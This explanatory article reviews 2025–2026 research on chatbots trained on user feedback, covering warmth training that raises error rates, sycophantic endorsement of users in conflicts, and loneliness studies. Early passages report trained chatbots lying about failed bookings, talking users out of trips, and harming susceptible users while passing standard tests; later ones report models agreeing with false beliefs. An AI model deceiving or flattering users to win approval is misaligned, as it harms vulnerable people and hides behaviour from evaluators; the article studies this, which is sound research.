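Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. A company that looked at average user ratings would see an improvement.

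Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding safety examples to the training data. Even at up to 75% of the data, these barely reduced harmful replies to users with personal problems, although they improved scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

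### What carries over to real chatbots

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but it does not measure how often that happens in practice. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback does not represent real users in every setting. They consider it plausible that some minorities of users would give such feedback, which would be enough for their argument. They also acknowledge that one task was unrealistic, in which simulated users rated the chatbot more highly after a harmful action went well for them.

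The simulated ratings were also the model's only reward, while Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI used several signals. Real reactions are much rarer than simulated ones, although a large company can still collect many of them. If 2% of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data came from susceptible users, the reward model would have had 2,000 examples of what pleased them.

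Real chatbots have clues about their users from earlier messages and sometimes from stored memories. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The GPT-4o update supports the idea that user feedback can reward bad advice, but it isn't an example of a chatbot singling out vulnerable users, because the shift in behaviour was broad. Companies could look for such targeting by comparing how a chatbot replies to the same request from users with different histories, instead of averaging over all users.

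### Why a returning user may not be well served

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to learn from their users. Irvine and colleagues point out that paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Real users also bring problems that nobody thought to test, and their reactions quickly reveal obvious failures.

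Paid annotators are also an imperfect standard. Nie and colleagues trained reward models on annotators' choices, and the models correctly predicted about 71% to 73% of choices on which three annotators agreed, but only about 60% when each label came from a single annotator.

Retention is hard to interpret because people may return to a chatbot because they find it useful, because they are lonely, or out of habit. Someone who gets good advice about a breakup and no longer needs the chatbot counts as a lost user. Unlike a thumbs-up, retention after 30 days can expose flattery that people tire of within a week, but it can't distinguish dependence from satisfaction. The company papers report changes in reactions and use, but not whether people were better off.

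The companies' stated goals differ. Irvine and colleagues consider engagement and entertainment the critical qualities to optimise in a social chatbot, and Nie and colleagues set out to increase how often and how much people used Meta's characters. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether users did what they came to do. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI also planned to suggest breaks during long sessions.

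OpenAI tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. For people who want a quick answer, this is a better measure than time spent, because a faster reply doesn't count against the chatbot. But when someone comes back every evening because they have nobody else to talk to, it's hard to tell from the number of visits whether the chatbot is helping. A company could learn more by running an A/B test and asking people in each group several weeks later how they are sleeping, whether they are seeing friends and whether they want to use the chatbot less.

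## What pleasing chatbots do to their users, evidence from 2025 and 2026

The companies that trained chatbots on users' reactions measured how much people used the chatbots, but not whether the conversations helped people. In 2025 and 2026, other researchers studied the effects more directly. In experiments, people rated flattering advice more highly even though it left them less willing to resolve a quarrel, and language models trained to sound warm made more factual errors. The evidence on loneliness is weaker. People who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier, but the studies don't show that chatbots cause the loneliness.

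### Training models to sound like a friend

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style affects a model's accuracy. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 of ChatGPT's replies to sound warmer. The instructions were to write like a close and supportive friend who offers reassurance, validates feelings and says "we", but to keep every fact the same. They appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

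The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. To check that the models had become warmer, they used GPT-2 to compare how probable a reply $y$ was after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said":

$$\text{warmth}(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{friend}) - \log P(y \mid \text{stranger})$$

A reply that is twice as probable after the first phrase scores 0.69. Human raters also found the retrained models warmer.

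Each model answered factual questions before and after the training. In some versions of a question, the user also mentioned a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. In others, the user claimed to believe a wrong answer. The researchers analysed 439,792 responses, which GPT-4o scored, and checked a sample of the scores against human judgements. These are the results for the plain questions:

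| Subject | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 percentage points, from original error rates of between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than any of these averages. A statement from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, describes this as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which is a relative increase. Relative to the original error rates, the average increase was about 60%.

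The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration or deference. In one published example, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The warm model replied that opinions differed, while the original said the landings were real.

When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was about 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Sycophancy doesn't explain the whole gap, because the warm models were already about 7 points worse on the plain questions. The wrong belief added roughly 4 points to the gap.

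### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold and direct. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower.

This control also helps rule out another explanation, that GPT-4o accidentally dropped facts while making the replies warmer. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the first rewriting had lost facts, the cold models should have become less accurate too. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles differ in more than warmth. The cold replies were also blunter, and bluntness may make it easier to contradict someone.

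The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but accounting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. They refused harmful requests as often as the originals did and matched them on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

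Ibrahim told PsyPost, in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, that she didn't think the lesson was "warmth is bad". The results support her caution, because they cover only one way of making a chatbot warm. The researchers also note that people may rarely disclose emotions and ask a factual question in the same message.

### Whether the result applies to reinforcement learning

The five models learned by imitation, without any reward, so the study isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Simply instructing three of the models to be warm also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent, so the effect isn't limited to one training method.

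Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse or better, depending on what it rewards. A reward for warmth alone could push the policy towards replies far warmer than any in the rewritten conversations, but a developer can also reward accuracy. Suppose a sad user states a false belief. A kind correction scores 0.7 for warmth and 1 for accuracy, while kind agreement scores 0.9 for warmth and 0 for accuracy. The correction earns the higher total if accuracy has more than a fifth of the weight of warmth.

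Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both qualities, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They didn't test either remedy.

The *RLVER* experiments used reinforcement learning to make a small chatbot more comforting, and its mathematics score barely fell. The chatbot may still make more mistakes elsewhere, as most of Ibrahim and colleagues' models did even though they kept their scores on standard tests. To check, researchers would need to ask it factual questions with and without a sad remark or a mistaken belief.

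### Taking the user's side

Rewarding accuracy is harder when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, because no program can look up who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared chatbots' advice with people's instead. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The endorsement rate is

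$$\frac{\text{replies that explicitly endorse}}{\text{replies that explicitly endorse} + \text{replies that explicitly don't}}.$$

| Messages | Number | Models' average rate | People's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | about 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | 47% | – |

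The paper describes the models' rate for general advice as 48% higher than people's. The 87% in the table is based on reading this as 48 percentage points, as the labels on the paper's chart suggest.

The formula excludes replies that give no clear verdict. For the statements about harmful actions, the typical model gave an explicit verdict in only 1,432 of 6,560 cases. A rate of 47% therefore means that roughly one reply in ten endorsed the action, which is still a lot for actions such as forging a signature.

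The Reddit comparison is one-sided because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers the community had condemned, so a model whose output always faulted the poster would have matched Reddit's judgements perfectly. Still, the models' responses often supported users against a clear consensus, and this result held when the researchers used crowdworkers' judgements instead of Reddit's. Companies have since released newer models, so these rates may not describe current chatbots.

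### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The table shows the estimated effect of flattering replies compared with critical ones, on seven-point scales.

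| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Quality rating | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

A company choosing between the two chatbots by ratings or expected return visits would have picked the flattering one. Participants also trusted it more and often called it objective or fair. But it left them more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

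One reason may be that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. If so, a developer might reduce the harm by rewarding replies that consider the other side, but the researchers didn't test this.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them reconsider. In the live chats, no independent person judged who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. The researchers also measured what people intended to do immediately after the chats, not whether they made up with the other person.

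Tone made no significant difference to people's judgements. A neutral, machine-like reply that took the user's side was about as persuasive as a warm one. Making a chatbot sound colder would not solve this problem unless its advice also changed. People who were told that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than one they believed a person had written, but it influenced them just as much.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

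These experiments covered a single reply or conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice instructed to be more expressive and responsive. They also assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

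Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Some of the gap between text and voice may be due to the time it takes to speak a reply, but that wouldn't explain why people spent about 11% longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one.

The first version of the paper reported that people who used either of the chatbot's two voices ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text for the same amount of time. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no overall differences between the assigned groups.

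The results may have changed because the first analysis compared only people with equal use. The type of chatbot affected how long people used it, so this comparison undoes part of the randomisation. The effects were also tiny. The neutral voice, for example, lowered loneliness by 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a standard error of about 0.03 for comparing groups of this size, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

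People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum, so this finding is a correlation. Someone having a bad month might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result.

Loneliness fell slightly on average during the trial, and so did time spent with other people. Neither change is good evidence that chatbots had an effect, because every participant used one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have been responsible.

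The trial also provides little evidence about people who depend on companion apps. About 72% of participants had never used one, and average use was barely above the required five minutes. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a parallel study of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A trial of ordinary users or an A/B test could miss both harm and benefit to these people.

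### People who confide in companions

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who had already chosen to use Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. 刘 (2026) reports in *你会和AI掏心掏肺吗*, an article for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that 244 of them also shared their complete chat histories.

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that fewer than 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half called their chatbot a friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the chat histories showed people seeking emotional or social support. Users' stated reasons for using a chatbot may therefore reveal little about how attached they are to it.

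The link between chatbot use and well-being depended on the user. 刘 reports that people who chatted often and found it meaningful had higher well-being. But heavy use was linked to lower well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in. Sharing sensitive information with the chatbot was also linked to lower well-being, although confiding in another person usually brings people closer.

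Diyi Yang, one of the researchers, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Her claim goes further than the study can show, because the study found associations and not causes, as El Cronista notes in *Hablar de los problemas personales con la IA*. A person with few friends who has just lost a job might confide in a chatbot more and also have lower well-being, even if the chatbot did not cause the lower well-being.

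The Stanford researchers suggest that confiding in a chatbot helps less because it can't share experiences of its own, though it can appear to. Flash, a Greek news site, describes related experiments in *Τα chatbots «δένονται» περισσότερο με τους ανθρώπους*. Young adults exchanged personal questions with a partner they believed was human. Those whose partner was actually an AI felt closer to it than the others felt to a human partner, possibly because the AI wrote more about emotions and personal thoughts. When participants believed their partner was an AI, they wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still felt some closeness.

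These findings raise a problem for rewards based on self-disclosure, such as the one in *AURA*, a survey chatbot that received a higher reward when people used more first-person pronouns. A companion chatbot trained this way could get lonely people to confide in it without making them any less lonely.

### Evidence of benefits

Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which even short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports both gains and losses. A reward based on the user's mood could capture an improvement in mental health, but it would miss a friendship that faded because the user stopped calling.

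There is also little basis for calling heavy use an addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that found people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. The reviewers concluded that the studies don't establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

A stronger test would randomly offer a companion chatbot to some lonely people and not to others, follow both groups for several months, and measure time with friends as well as mood.

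### Proposals for regulation

Cheng and colleagues doubt that competition will reduce flattery, since users prefer it. They call flattery a distinct and unregulated category of harm, and propose that regulators require companies to test for it before releasing a model. PhillyVoice reports that the American Psychological Association urged US federal regulators in 2025 to introduce more safeguards for chatbots.

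The endorsement rate would need some changes before regulators could use it in such a test. A company could pass by training its chatbot to disapprove of everyone, so the test should include users who were in the right. It should also count replies that avoid a verdict, because people often take them as approval. Less evidence supports limits on daily use, since the link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation.
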